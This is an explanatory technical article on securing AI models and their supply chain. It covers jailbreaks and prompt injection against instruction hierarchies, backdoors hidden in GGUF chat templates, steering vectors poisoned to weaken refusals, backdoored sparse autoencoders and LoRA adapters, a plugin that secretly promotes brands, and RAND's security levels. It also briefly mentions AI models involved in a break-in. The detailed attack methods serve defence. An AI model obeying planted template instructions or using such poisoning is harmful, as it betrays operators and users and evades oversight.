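where ≻ means "takes precedence over". History is the earlier conversation, and a tool message is anything the model fetches, such as a web page or an email. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this order to describe two common attacks. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction overrides the operator's safety rules. In a prompt injection, text returned by a tool overrides the user. The May change to Grok was neither of these, because whoever made it wrote at the top of the order, where the model is supposed to obey.

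Developers teach a model which instructions take priority by training it on examples in which instructions conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a version with two levels, in which the system prompt outranks the user. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt. The model being trained then earned rewards for following the system prompt and refusing only the conflicting part of the request. For example, if the system prompt limits answers to 50 words and the user asks for 500 words on aspirin, the model should still write about aspirin, but within 50 words. The other half of the prompts contained no conflict, which presumably keeps the model from learning to distrust every user.

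This training makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can give the user's request so much weight that an unsafe request overrides the system prompt. The paper tries to correct this through the model's activations while the model runs. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* tested models with a capture-the-flag game, in which the attacker wins by extracting a hidden piece of text, and about 80% of the models gave up secrets from their system prompts. That figure is the share of models that leaked, so it doesn't show how often a single attack works, but it does show that most of the models tested couldn't be relied on to follow a fairly simple instruction to keep a secret.

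The same words can be an instruction in one conversation and plain information in another, which is part of the difficulty. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* gives the example of an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. When an email arrives through a tool, the model only has to process its contents in one context, but in another the same email amounts to a request for those details, which the model should refuse.

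The pharmacists would encounter this constantly. If one of them asks the model to summarise a supplier's email that says "please send your current stock list", the model should report the request. If she asks it to deal with the email, whether it should send the list depends on the system prompt. A rule that the model must ignore every instruction in an email would make it useless for dealing with emails like this one.

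Four roles may also be too few. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* points out that models learn a fixed set of role labels in training, while an AI agent may take text from many sources that deserve different amounts of trust. A head pharmacist, a trainee and a patient writing in the same conversation would all have the role of user. The operator could describe their ranks in the system prompt, but the model would then have to judge from the text who is speaking, and the PIN attack exploits that kind of judgement.

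### Marking every token with its source

Markers show only where a message starts, so in a long email the nearest marker may be thousands of tokens back. Some designs therefore label every token inside the model.

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Normally the word "stop" gets the same embedding whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. One way to separate them is to add a second list that depends on the source:

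*e′ = e + s*

where *e* is the ordinary embedding and *s* is a list that the model learns for system text, user text or fetched data. Another is to rotate the embeddings of data and leave those of instructions alone. With only two numbers per token, a quarter turn changes (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The length stays the same and the turn is reversible, so the model loses no information about the word, but every later layer can tell that it came from data.

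The server applies the label from its own record of where the text came from, so an attacker can't change it by writing "SYSTEM INSTRUCTION" or anything else, which is an advantage over markers and wording. However, the model still has to learn how the label should affect its behaviour, and an adaptive attacker can search for wording that gets a response despite the label. The label also identifies the source of a sentence but doesn't establish whether the model should act on it, which was the difficulty with the supplier's email. Since the developer has to train the model with these labels, a company that uses somebody else's model through an online service can't add them.

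The pharmacy company shouldn't rely on the model's obedience to enforce the few rules that matter most. An ordinary program can compare every dose in an answer with a table of licensed maximums and block the answer if any dose is too high. The program doesn't follow instructions in text, so no wording in an email can override the limit.

### Instructions hidden in chat templates

The software that joins the messages together follows a chat template, a short program that usually comes with the model. The template sets the order of the messages and the position of the markers. It can also add its own text, which makes it a convenient place to hide an instruction.

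*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains how this works with GGUF, a file format that packs a whole model into one file. The file starts with a short header, followed by metadata (the settings, the tokenizer's configuration and the chat template) and then the weights. An attacker can change the template with ordinary editing tools, without access to the training machines or the victim's servers, and the software that runs the model will read the changed template automatically.

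*BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack that adds a hidden instruction right after the system prompt. The instruction specifies a trigger and the output the model should produce when the trigger appears. The attacker then publishes the altered model or gives it to the victim. This creates a backdoor like those planted through poisoned data, but without any training or change to the weights.

The attack in *BadTemplate* targets classification tasks, in which the model picks one label from a short list. A pharmacist's question has many more possible answers, so the model might follow a hidden instruction less consistently when answering one.

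A template is a program, so it could also check for the trigger and insert the instruction only when the trigger appears. An engineer who printed the complete prompt for a few ordinary questions would then find nothing wrong.

The template places the attacker's sentence in the system message, so signing the system prompt gives no protection if the server checks the signature before the template runs. Instruction priority does not help either, because a model that has learned to prioritise the operator's instructions will probably follow the attacker's sentence more faithfully than a badly trained model would.

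The defence is fairly simple because a template is text, usually short. The company can read it, compare it with the original developer's version and record its hash. A hash of the weights alone does not reveal an altered template or computation graph, so the signature has to cover the complete GGUF file. In other formats, the template is often in a small separate file, which the signature also has to cover. Anyone who downloads a compressed copy from a volunteer should compare the template first, since compression changes the weights but gives no reason to change the template.

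## Poisoned steering vectors

Unlike a chat template, a steering vector cannot be understood by reading it, because it is a list of thousands of numbers. People already download these vectors from strangers. Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and llama.cpp, a free program for running language models, applies a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes the sharing of vectors as small compared with that of whole models, and reports that a poisoned vector can weaken a model's refusals while still doing its advertised job.

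### Making and applying a steering vector

Suppose the pharmacy company wants its model to answer in Spanish. An engineer writes pairs of texts that ask the same question, one of them ending with an instruction to answer in Spanish. She runs all the texts through the model and records the activations at one layer, after the last token of each text. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

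*v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)*

What the two groups share cancels out, so *v* mostly represents the trait. When the model answers a pharmacist, the software replaces the activations *h* at the same layer with *h′ = h + αv*, where α sets the strength of the steering.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Here the first number stands for Spanish and the second for willingness to comply with harmful requests. If the averages are (1.8, 1.0) with the trait and (0.9, 1.0) without it, then *v* = (0.9, 0). With α = 2, an activation of (0.5, 0.3) becomes (2.3, 0.3), so the model moves towards Spanish without becoming more willing to comply with harmful requests.

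A negative α pushes the model away from the trait, and a very large α can make it repeat itself endlessly. Some software adds the vector only while the model processes the prompt. Other software also adds it for every token the model generates, which has a stronger effect at the same α.

### Why v and α need as much protection as the weights

Adding *αv* at every token has the same effect as changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output and that is stored with the network's weights. An attacker who controls *v* and α can therefore do whatever write access to that bias would allow, while replacing far less data than the full set of weights. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers and takes up about 8 kilobytes, while the weights take up 16 gigabytes.

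A steering vector can make a model less safe even when nobody has tampered with the vector. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested ordinary vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. One Qwen model complied with 4% of harmful requests without steering, 42% with a vector for "self-awareness", and 80% when the requests also used a simple jailbreak. Most changes were under 15 percentage points without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, the largest increase in the attack success rate was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

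A trait's name was a poor predictor of its effect. Steering towards sycophancy usually made the models easier to attack, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. The steering vector's alignment with a refusal-suppressing direction, *r*, was a better predictor. Researchers estimate *r* by subtracting a model's mean activation on harmful requests from its mean activation on harmless ones. They measure alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In five of the six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected attack success under one type of jailbreak, but it explained almost none in the smallest model.

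*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that harmless-looking steering moved the model's activations for harmful requests towards the region where those for harmless requests normally lie. The steering also made the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal, which matters because the first few tokens largely determine whether the rest of the answer complies.

An attacker may not need to modify *v*. If the company has a well-tested vector that makes the model more cautious, changing α from 1 to −1 would make the model less cautious, and the hash of the vector file would still match.

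### Poisoned example texts

In a June 2026 study, Aidakhmetov and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome and EPFL tested what happens when someone publishes a steering vector with malicious intent. The attacker offers a bundle containing the example texts, the vector, a recommended α and a certificate that the vector really comes from those texts. The attacker has changed a few words in the texts, mostly to near-synonyms such as "describe" for "write" or "concise" for "short". Choosing these words requires access to the model's weights, so the attack works only on open-weight models.

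In the two-number example, the changed words might shift the average with the trait to (1.8, 1.2) and the average without it to (0.9, 0.8). The difference is *v* = (0.9, 0.4). The vector pushes the model towards Spanish exactly as before, but it also pushes the model to comply with harmful requests.

The team tested Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, each with four traits: answering in Spanish, in French, in lowercase letters and with bold text. For each of the eight combinations of model and trait, the team used 20 pairs of texts and repeated the attack three times. The attack changed only 4–6% of the tokens, or about 120 words across 40 texts. One attack took about ten minutes on a single GPU.

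The team then gave each steered model 100 harmful requests, and three other language models judged the answers by majority vote. With the poisoned vectors, the success rate was between 20% and 55%, 19 to 51 points higher than with clean vectors at the same α. The largest rise was for lowercase on Llama, from 4% to 55%, although results varied considerably across the three attacks on that pair. The attacker chose α to maximise the number of harmful answers, so a user who picked a weaker setting would probably see lower rates.

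On harmless requests, six of the eight poisoned vectors produced the advertised trait about as often as the clean ones, within 7 percentage points. The other two produced it 8 and 11 points more often, so a user who compared the two versions might prefer the poisoned one. The poisoned lowercase vector for Gemma would have failed an ordinary check, because even the clean version produced lowercase only 14% of the time.

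The researchers didn't test a model with more than 8 billion weights, and they targeted only refusals.

### Why the certificate still passes

A careful user would recompute the vector from the published texts, read those texts, and try the vector on a few harmless questions. Each check would probably pass.

Recomputing a poisoned steering vector *v* from its source texts gives exactly the published numbers, because the attacker calculated it correctly. A certificate can show that *v* is the difference between two averages, but the harm comes from the texts that produced those averages. Repeating a training run to check it has the same weakness if the data is poisoned. A signature doesn't help either if the attacker signed the vector.

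Reading the texts is no better at detecting the attack, because each changed word looks like a normal choice. When asked to look for harmful or tampered entries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts, or about 2%, although it flagged all 128 openly harmful requests in a control group and none of the 320 clean texts. Eleven of the 17 came from a single text about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the attack had replaced "refrigerator" with words that sounded alarming next to a child.

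This audit is slightly more useful than the 2% figure implies, because a user can reject a whole bundle after one flagged text, and the audit flagged no clean texts. But 17 flags can expose at most 17 of the 24 poisoned bundles, and probably fewer. An attacker could also run the same audit first and replace any texts it flags.

Harmless questions test only the vector's advertised trait. Its effect on refusals appears when somebody makes a harmful request, which few people would think to do when testing a vector for Spanish output.

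### Removing the harmful direction

If the defender can estimate the refusal-suppressing direction, she can subtract that part of the vector. Let *r* have length 1. The dot product *v·r*, which multiplies the matching numbers of the two lists and adds up the results, gives the size of the part of *v* that points along *r*. The repaired vector is

*v − (v·r)r*

For *v* = (0.9, 0.4) and *r* = (0, 1), the calculation goes as follows:

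1. The dot product is 0.9 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.
2. The part to remove is 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.4).
3. The repaired vector is (0.9, 0.4) − (0, 0.4) = (0.9, 0).

The vector still pushes the model towards Spanish but no longer towards compliance. The defender doesn't need the original texts or any evidence that the vector is poisoned, so she can treat every vector she downloads this way.

On average, the repair recovered about 82% of the gap between poisoned and clean vectors. For example, if a clean vector gave a success rate of 5% and a poisoned one 45%, the repaired vector would give about 12%. The advertised trait changed by at most 9 points in either direction. The repair hardly changed clean vectors, because they were already almost at right angles to *r*. Their absolute cosine similarity with *r* was at most 0.10, compared with 0.22 to 0.59 for the poisoned vectors.

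### Directions the defender doesn't know

The subtraction removes only the component along *r*. Suppose vectors have a third number, and raising it also weakens refusals. If *r* = (0, 1, 0), removing that component from *v* = (0.9, 0.4, 0.3) leaves (0.9, 0, 0.3), which still weakens refusals through the third number.

Real models seem to have several such directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing for safety or because a request is unclear. Each category had its own direction, and removing one direction left some of the refusal mechanism in place.

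Li and colleagues reported that removing the refusal direction consistently reduced the side effects of their honest vectors. Five months later, two members of that team published a less favourable result in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). They steered three models towards traits such as power-seeking and self-awareness and measured the average success of several kinds of attack.

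| Model | No steering | Steering | Known direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the known direction undid only 13%, 45% and 15% of the rise caused by steering. The difference from 82% is probably due to how the vectors came to weaken refusals. In the June study, the attacker turned the vectors towards *r*, and the defender then removed that same *r*. The later study used untampered vectors, and much of their effect on refusals came from directions other than *r*.

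The last column shows a method Li and Kasneci call CAST, which uses the same subtraction but learns the direction to remove separately for each vector. Training searches for a direction whose removal restores refusals, while limiting any change to the intended steering effect and any increase in refusals of harmless requests. CAST did much better on all three models and also helped against types of jailbreak not used in training. But it needs a new training run for each vector, and Li and Kasneci tested it only on honest vectors, so how well it would repair a poisoned one is unknown.

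Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, but against a different defence, in which the defender rejected any vector whose cosine similarity with *r* was above a limit. The attacker knew the limit and looked for the most harmful vector below it. With a limit of 0.10, the success rate on Llama with the lowercase trait fell from 55% to 5.7%, barely above the clean vector's 4.3%. The attacker regained only 3% of the gap between 4.3% and 55%, and about 8% even with a limit of 0.30.

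This is encouraging, but it covers one trait on one model, and the limit has survived only a rather weak adaptive attack. The attacker kept targeting the *r* that the defender was watching, when he could have targeted another refusal direction. His search also reached only 0.21 when the limit was 0.30, so a better search might have done more damage. The subtraction's 82% comes only from poisoned vectors that weren't designed to get past it.

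### Eight steering libraries and a plugin that advertises

A downloaded vector passes through a software library that adds it to the activations. In October 2026, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight such libraries, including llama.cpp's steering feature and one from IBM. They found the same gaps almost everywhere:

- None of the eight checked a digital signature or a hash.
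- All eight let a plugin read and change the activations at any layer, and none limited how strongly.
- Seven gave plugins access to the computer's files.
- Four could run code hidden in a plugin while loading it, as with pickle files.
- None monitored the model for unusual activations or output while it ran.

A steering library is meant to change activations, so its access to any layer is easier to justify than its lack of limits and checks. A hash check, for example, takes only a few lines of code.

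To show the risk, the researchers built a plugin advertised as making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. It did so, raising refusals from 16% to 100% on one Mistral model, but it also made the model promote a chosen brand when people asked for product advice. The team tested it on five models with six brands: Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Nike, Adidas, Tesla and Mercedes.

The paper's headline result is a success rate of up to 97.8%, counting any answer that names the brand as a success. That figure is for Coca-Cola on Llama 3.1, which named the brand in 26.7% of answers without the plugin. The paper's results include a higher rate, 100% for Nike on the same model, but Nike already appeared in almost half of that model's answers without the plugin. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and brand, the plugin raised the rate from about 33% to 82%. This average is a better guide to what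 an advertiser could expect.

A test with harmful requests would have caught the poisoned vectors from June, but this plugin would score very well on one. A similar plugin could make the pharmacy model favour one manufacturer's medicines, and each recommendation might look reasonable on its own.

The plugin also contains a small component that selects which of the plugin's two functions to apply and starts working when the library loads the file. A library that accepted only a plain vector and a strength would therefore reject the plugin in its present form.

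Yan and colleagues propose a run-time defence called Scrubbing, which dampens unusually strong changes to the activations and corrects how the activations develop from layer to layer. They say it cut the attack success rate by 80% "under the evaluated configuration", but the paper gives no table of results for this claim and doesn't report how much useful steering the defence removes. Cutting a 97.8% success rate by 80% would leave about 20%, which is lower than the rate at which Llama named Coca-Cola without any plugin. Either the 80% figure comes from a different combination, or the defence also suppresses ordinary mentions of the brand.

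The paper reports no adaptive attack on Scrubbing either. An attacker who knew that the defence looks for strong changes would presumably try several weak ones, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against such an attacker.

### Backdoored autoencoders and adapters

Engineers can also steer a model with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network. Its encoder breaks an activation down into a few active features, ideally ones that people can name, such as "asks about a dose". An engineer can turn one feature up or down before the decoder rebuilds the activation from those features. The rebuilt activation then replaces the original, so whoever controls the decoder can influence everything the model does afterwards.

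Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, changed only the autoencoders' decoders, not their encoders or the language models. The altered autoencoders caused three language models to insert into their programs a harmless line that prints "Hello World". This happened in 88% to 92% of programming tasks, taking the median across each model's layers, and never with the original autoencoders.

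People usually judge an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds activations and how useful its features are. The main score for how well the model still predicts text moved by at most about half a point on Gemma and Llama. On Qwen, it fell by up to 16 points, a drop that a user might notice by comparing the file with the original. The features looked the same in every case because the encoder hadn't changed.

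A version with a trigger was much less reliable. It was supposed to add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and omit it for 2023. At the best layer of Gemma, it handled both years correctly in 98.6% of tasks, but the median across layers was 9% for Gemma, 10% for Qwen and 14% for Llama. The practical risk is also limited for now, because some autoencoders harm the model even without a backdoor. With the original autoencoders for Llama, the median share of programming tasks the model solved fell from 68% to 20%. Few companies would keep such an autoencoder running in a product.

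Adapters, small files that store the changes from fine-tuning, are far more common than steering vectors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of them and that people often use them after no more than a quick check. An adapter changes how the model calculates its activations at many layers, so it can carry a backdoor just as a fully fine-tuned model can.

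It may be possible to screen adapters for backdoors without running them. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier trained on 20 statistics calculated from each adapter's weights. The classifier correctly sorted every unseen test adapter for three families of small models. It may be less accurate against future attacks, because an attacker who knew which statistics it used could try to train a backdoored adapter to match clean ones on those statistics.

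Steering can also defend against a backdoored adapter. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a trusted base model's refusal direction before and after loading the adapter. Backdoored adapters changed the direction much more than a clean one. The patch adds steering vectors at the last eight layers to push the model back towards its original refusals. Across five types of backdoor, it lowered the average attack success rate from 77% to 39% and from 74% to 40% on two Llama models, and from 78% to 50% on a Mistral model. Accuracy on the adapter's own task, solving school mathematics problems, fell by only one to two points.

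Preparing the patch takes less than 20 seconds, but four or five in ten attacks still succeed, so the patch does not make it safe to install an adapter from an unknown source. The patch is itself a set of steering vectors, and anyone who can change it can disable the defence.

### Signing a vector together with its limits

Ahlers and colleagues recommend protecting autoencoders with hashes, signatures and tests of the complete system, although they didn't evaluate these measures. Signing only the numbers in a steering vector wouldn't be enough, because the same numbers can have different effects in another model, at another layer or at another strength. The pharmacy company should therefore sign a single record that covers the numbers, model, layer and strength.

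| What the record contains | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hash of *v* | Replacing the vector |
| Hash of the model's weights | Using the vector with a different or newly fine-tuned model, where it may have another effect |
| Layer, and whether to steer the prompt, the answer or both | Applying an approved vector in an untested way |
| Lowest and highest permitted α | Reversing the vector or making it too strong |
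| Hashes of the example texts | Losing track of which vectors came from texts that later turn out to be poisoned |
| Tests performed, with results | Approving a vector for its advertised trait alone |

Before steering, the server checks the signature and compares each entry with the steering it is about to apply. If anything differs, it runs the model without the vector and alerts someone. If the vector is itself a safety measure, the server should stop instead. Vectors are small enough that the server can repeat the check for every conversation, as it can with a system prompt. It should also load vectors only from a format that holds nothing but numbers, which would keep out plugins that contain their own code.

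The limit on α prevents misuse of an approved vector but wouldn't reveal a poisoned one. In the June study, seven of the eight poisoned vectors were between 0.96 and 1.2 times as long as the clean ones, so they wouldn't have looked unusually strong.

Finding a poisoned vector therefore depends on the tests. Even the least effective vectors in that study made the model comply with 20% of harmful requests. If the company had spent an afternoon trying 20 such requests, the chance of the model refusing them all would have been 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The company should run the same requests without the vector for comparison, and add some common jailbreaks, since honest vectors did most of their damage in combination with those. It should also test at both ends of the permitted range for α.

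Hidden advertising is harder to find because nobody knows which product to ask about. The company could take a few hundred real questions from pharmacists, answer each with and without the vector, and compare the doses and product names. A vector for Spanish should change neither. If one manufacturer's name appears twice as often in the steered answers, somebody should find out why before signing.

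The effects of vectors can also add up. If the company uses one vector for Spanish and another for short answers, and each has a small component of 0.2 along *r*, their combined component is 0.4. Each might pass its own tests while the pair fails, so the company needs to test and approve every combination it plans to use.

The company could avoid most of the risk from outsiders by writing the example texts itself. The June study used only 20 pairs for each trait, and one employee could write 20 pairs in a day. The company would still need the tests, because Li and colleagues' vectors weakened refusals without any attacker. It would also need a second person to approve the texts, because an employee could poison them as easily as an outsider.

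## Rating the security of a whole AI developer

A company could sign every steering vector it uses and still leave its training code open to any employee, so anyone deciding whether to trust the company needs to judge all its defences together. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), provides the best-known scale for doing so. It sorts security measures into five levels, each corresponding to the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop.

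| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

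### How RAND assigned measures to levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. With the experts' help, it scored each method's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five categories of attacker. RAND generally assigned a measure against a method to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method.

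For example, if getting data out of a disconnected network scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five categories (invented figures), measures against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods are feasible only for the attackers at SL4 and SL5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

To reach a level, a developer needs the measures for that level and every level below it. Extra effort in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one way in. For example, strong encryption on one copy of the weights doesn't stop a thief from taking a forgotten second copy from an unprotected server.

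The requirements are much stricter at SL5 than at SL3. At SL3, the developer keeps its weights in a few central places, and staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. Several people must approve sensitive actions. An elite outside team, with access to the design and code, tries to break in and tests what an insider could do. At SL5, the developer stores all weights except those in production use on a completely isolated network, and supervises everyone who goes near the weights. It gets hardware and software only from its own staff or extremely reliable suppliers. If a production system fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it, even if customers have to wait.

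Adding layers improves security because an attacker must get through all of them. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all of them is one in 100 for two layers and one in 100 million for eight. Real layers are rarely that independent. For example, an administrator with the passwords to all eight could get through every one.

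The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An SL3 rating is therefore a rough expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often such a system stops an attack.

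### Which measures also prevent tampering

RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It left integrity to others and excluded poisoned training data from its list of attacks. Many of its measures still help against tampering, because a thief and a saboteur often need the same access.

| Measure | First required at | Does it also protect against changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | SL1 | Yes, if it limits writing as well as reading |
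| Logs that nobody can edit | SL2 | It can reveal changes made through logged routes |
| Approval by several people | SL3 | Yes, if it covers changes to weights, code and prompts |
| Frequent comparison with an approved system configuration | SL3 | Yes, for the software it covers |
| Restricted software for using the weights | SL3 | Only if it also blocks writing |
| Records of how software was built | SL4 | Yes, for software but not for training data |
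| Hardware limits on outgoing data | SL4 | No |
| Protection against leaked electronic signals | SL4 | No |
| Strict limits on hardware suppliers | SL5 | Yes, against components altered before delivery |

Comparing systems with an approved configuration could have exposed the altered PyTorch library at ByteDance. How much it helps to require approval from several people depends on which actions count as sensitive. RAND's definition covers direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and code or settings that affect the system's security. A system prompt doesn't clearly fit any of these, so a developer could satisfy the SL3 list and still let one employee rewrite the prompt, as xAI did in February 2025.

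A limit on outgoing data works against theft because frontier models are large. If the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day, stealing a terabyte of weights takes nearly three years. The limit doesn't protect against tampering in the same way, because an intruder who wants to change the model has to bring data in, and that data can be as small as a steering vector or one line of a system prompt.

Copies of a model still need protection against tampering after the model is public, even though they no longer need to be kept secret. A hospital that runs the pharmacy company's published model, for example, needs its own copy to be unaltered. RAND's claim that securing specific copies of a public model no longer has any value is therefore true only of secrecy.

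Protecting the secrecy of a model's weights can conflict with protecting their integrity. Every extra copy gives a thief another target, but a company needs a clean backup to recover from tampering. It can detect a change without a second copy by keeping a hash of the weights, which reveals nothing useful about them.

### Work on the highest level in 2025 and 2026

RAND judged in a 2024 report that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, later called for a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, started work in March 2025, aiming to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. It adds that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI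 research before developers reach that level.

In March 2026, the task force published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Unlike RAND's report, the draft makes integrity an explicit aim. It places the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Only tested and signed code may run there, and the processors themselves check the signatures. The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, which should prevent an engineer from editing a library on a training machine.

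Outside data first goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it for poisoned examples and other attacks, and people review what the software flags. The developer records which version of the detector screened each item, so it can rescreen items when the detector improves. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft therefore protects much better against an altered weight file than against a poisoned web page.

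The draft also treats AI models that might sabotage research as a kind of insider, but has no measures specific to them yet. Four months after its publication, OpenAI's models were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, so a later version needs to add such measures.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) extends RAND's scale to developers' research ideas. It lists 44 ways these ideas could leak and proposes five further levels. Like the earlier levels, these concern disclosure, so a developer could score well on both scales without anyone assessing its protection against tampering.

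### How secure the leading developers are

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, though some may be lower. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, although she expected this to become less common. RAND prohibits keeping weights on researchers' laptops from SL2 upwards.

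Leading developers have admitted that they can't yet stop sophisticated insiders. They could still merit a rating of SL3, which covers disgruntled employees acting without a state's help, but outsiders shouldn't take "protected against insiders" to mean protected against every insider.

The newsletter also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, on the day Anthropic launched a limited-release project. Using a model is different from changing it, but the case shows that limiting a model's release protects it only as well as the least careful organisation with access does. RAND's SL3 list includes a requirement that suppliers' security match the developer's own, and contractors are an obvious place to check whether it is met.

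The draft SL5 standard thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and Google DeepMind's former CISO. Thiergart and colleagues caution that being thanked doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document. The acknowledgements also aren't evidence that any of the three companies meets the standard.

Some specialists have assessed developers from the inside. The company Irregular sells security assessments, audits and simulated attacks to frontier developers and governments. One of its founders co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, and three of its employees co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, which recommends more of the services Irregular sells. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The field is small, so a customer should ask who paid for an assessment and whether the assessor helped write the criteria.

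### Lists of controls and outside audits

Checking a developer against a list of controls is the easiest kind of assessment to repeat. The most widely used list is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Overlays adapt it to particular kinds of system. NIST's SP 800-234 is an overlay for high-performance computing, and the draft SL5 standard is one for frontier AI.

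NIST's control on dual authorisation, for example, lets each organisation choose which actions need two people's approval. One developer might write "deleting weights" and another "any change to weights, prompts or training settings", and both could truthfully say they have the control. The SL5 overlay removes some of this freedom by emphasising operations on weights and their encryption keys. It also requires one of the two people to hold the highest of the overlay's five clearance levels.

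Illinois will soon require an outside check. Its 2026 law obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier text published by the Illinois General Assembly specified protection against internal and external parties. Unlike RAND's levels, the law therefore names tampering alongside theft. But the clause mentions only unreleased weights, so it may not cover an edited system prompt or a model that anyone can download.

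An independent auditor must examine these developers every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires an independent audit.

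Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor will check compliance with the law's framework requirements. Since each developer describes its own practices in its framework, a developer that promises little could pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The published reports will be most useful if they describe how well the developer protects its models as well as whether it complies.

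Auditors also need agreed methods. More than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important tasks in the field. They ranked specifications for top-tier simulated attacks second for cost-effectiveness. In July 2026, both were still listed as work to be done, less than 18 months before the first Illinois audits may begin.

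In another report, RAND examined seven US compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and warned that overly strict rules could limit innovation and shut out small firms.

### Testing defences by attacking them

A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, shows whether controls work in practice. RAND's framework, which is about theft, requires one by an outside organisation from SL2 upwards. At SL4, testers also try to get the weights out of the building.

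To test integrity, the testers need a different goal. The pharmacy company could give them an ordinary employee's account on a copy of its systems and ask them to change one weight, one training setting and one line of the system prompt. It should record how many changes succeed, how many its staff notice and how long they take to notice, because a change can do more damage the longer it goes undetected.

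Even if the staff notice all 20 planted changes, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ is about 5%). The calculation also assumes that a real attacker would make changes like the planted ones, but an attacker will probably look for a kind of change that nobody tested.

The best evidence of how much this matters comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had usually tested against fixed collections of old attacks or general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

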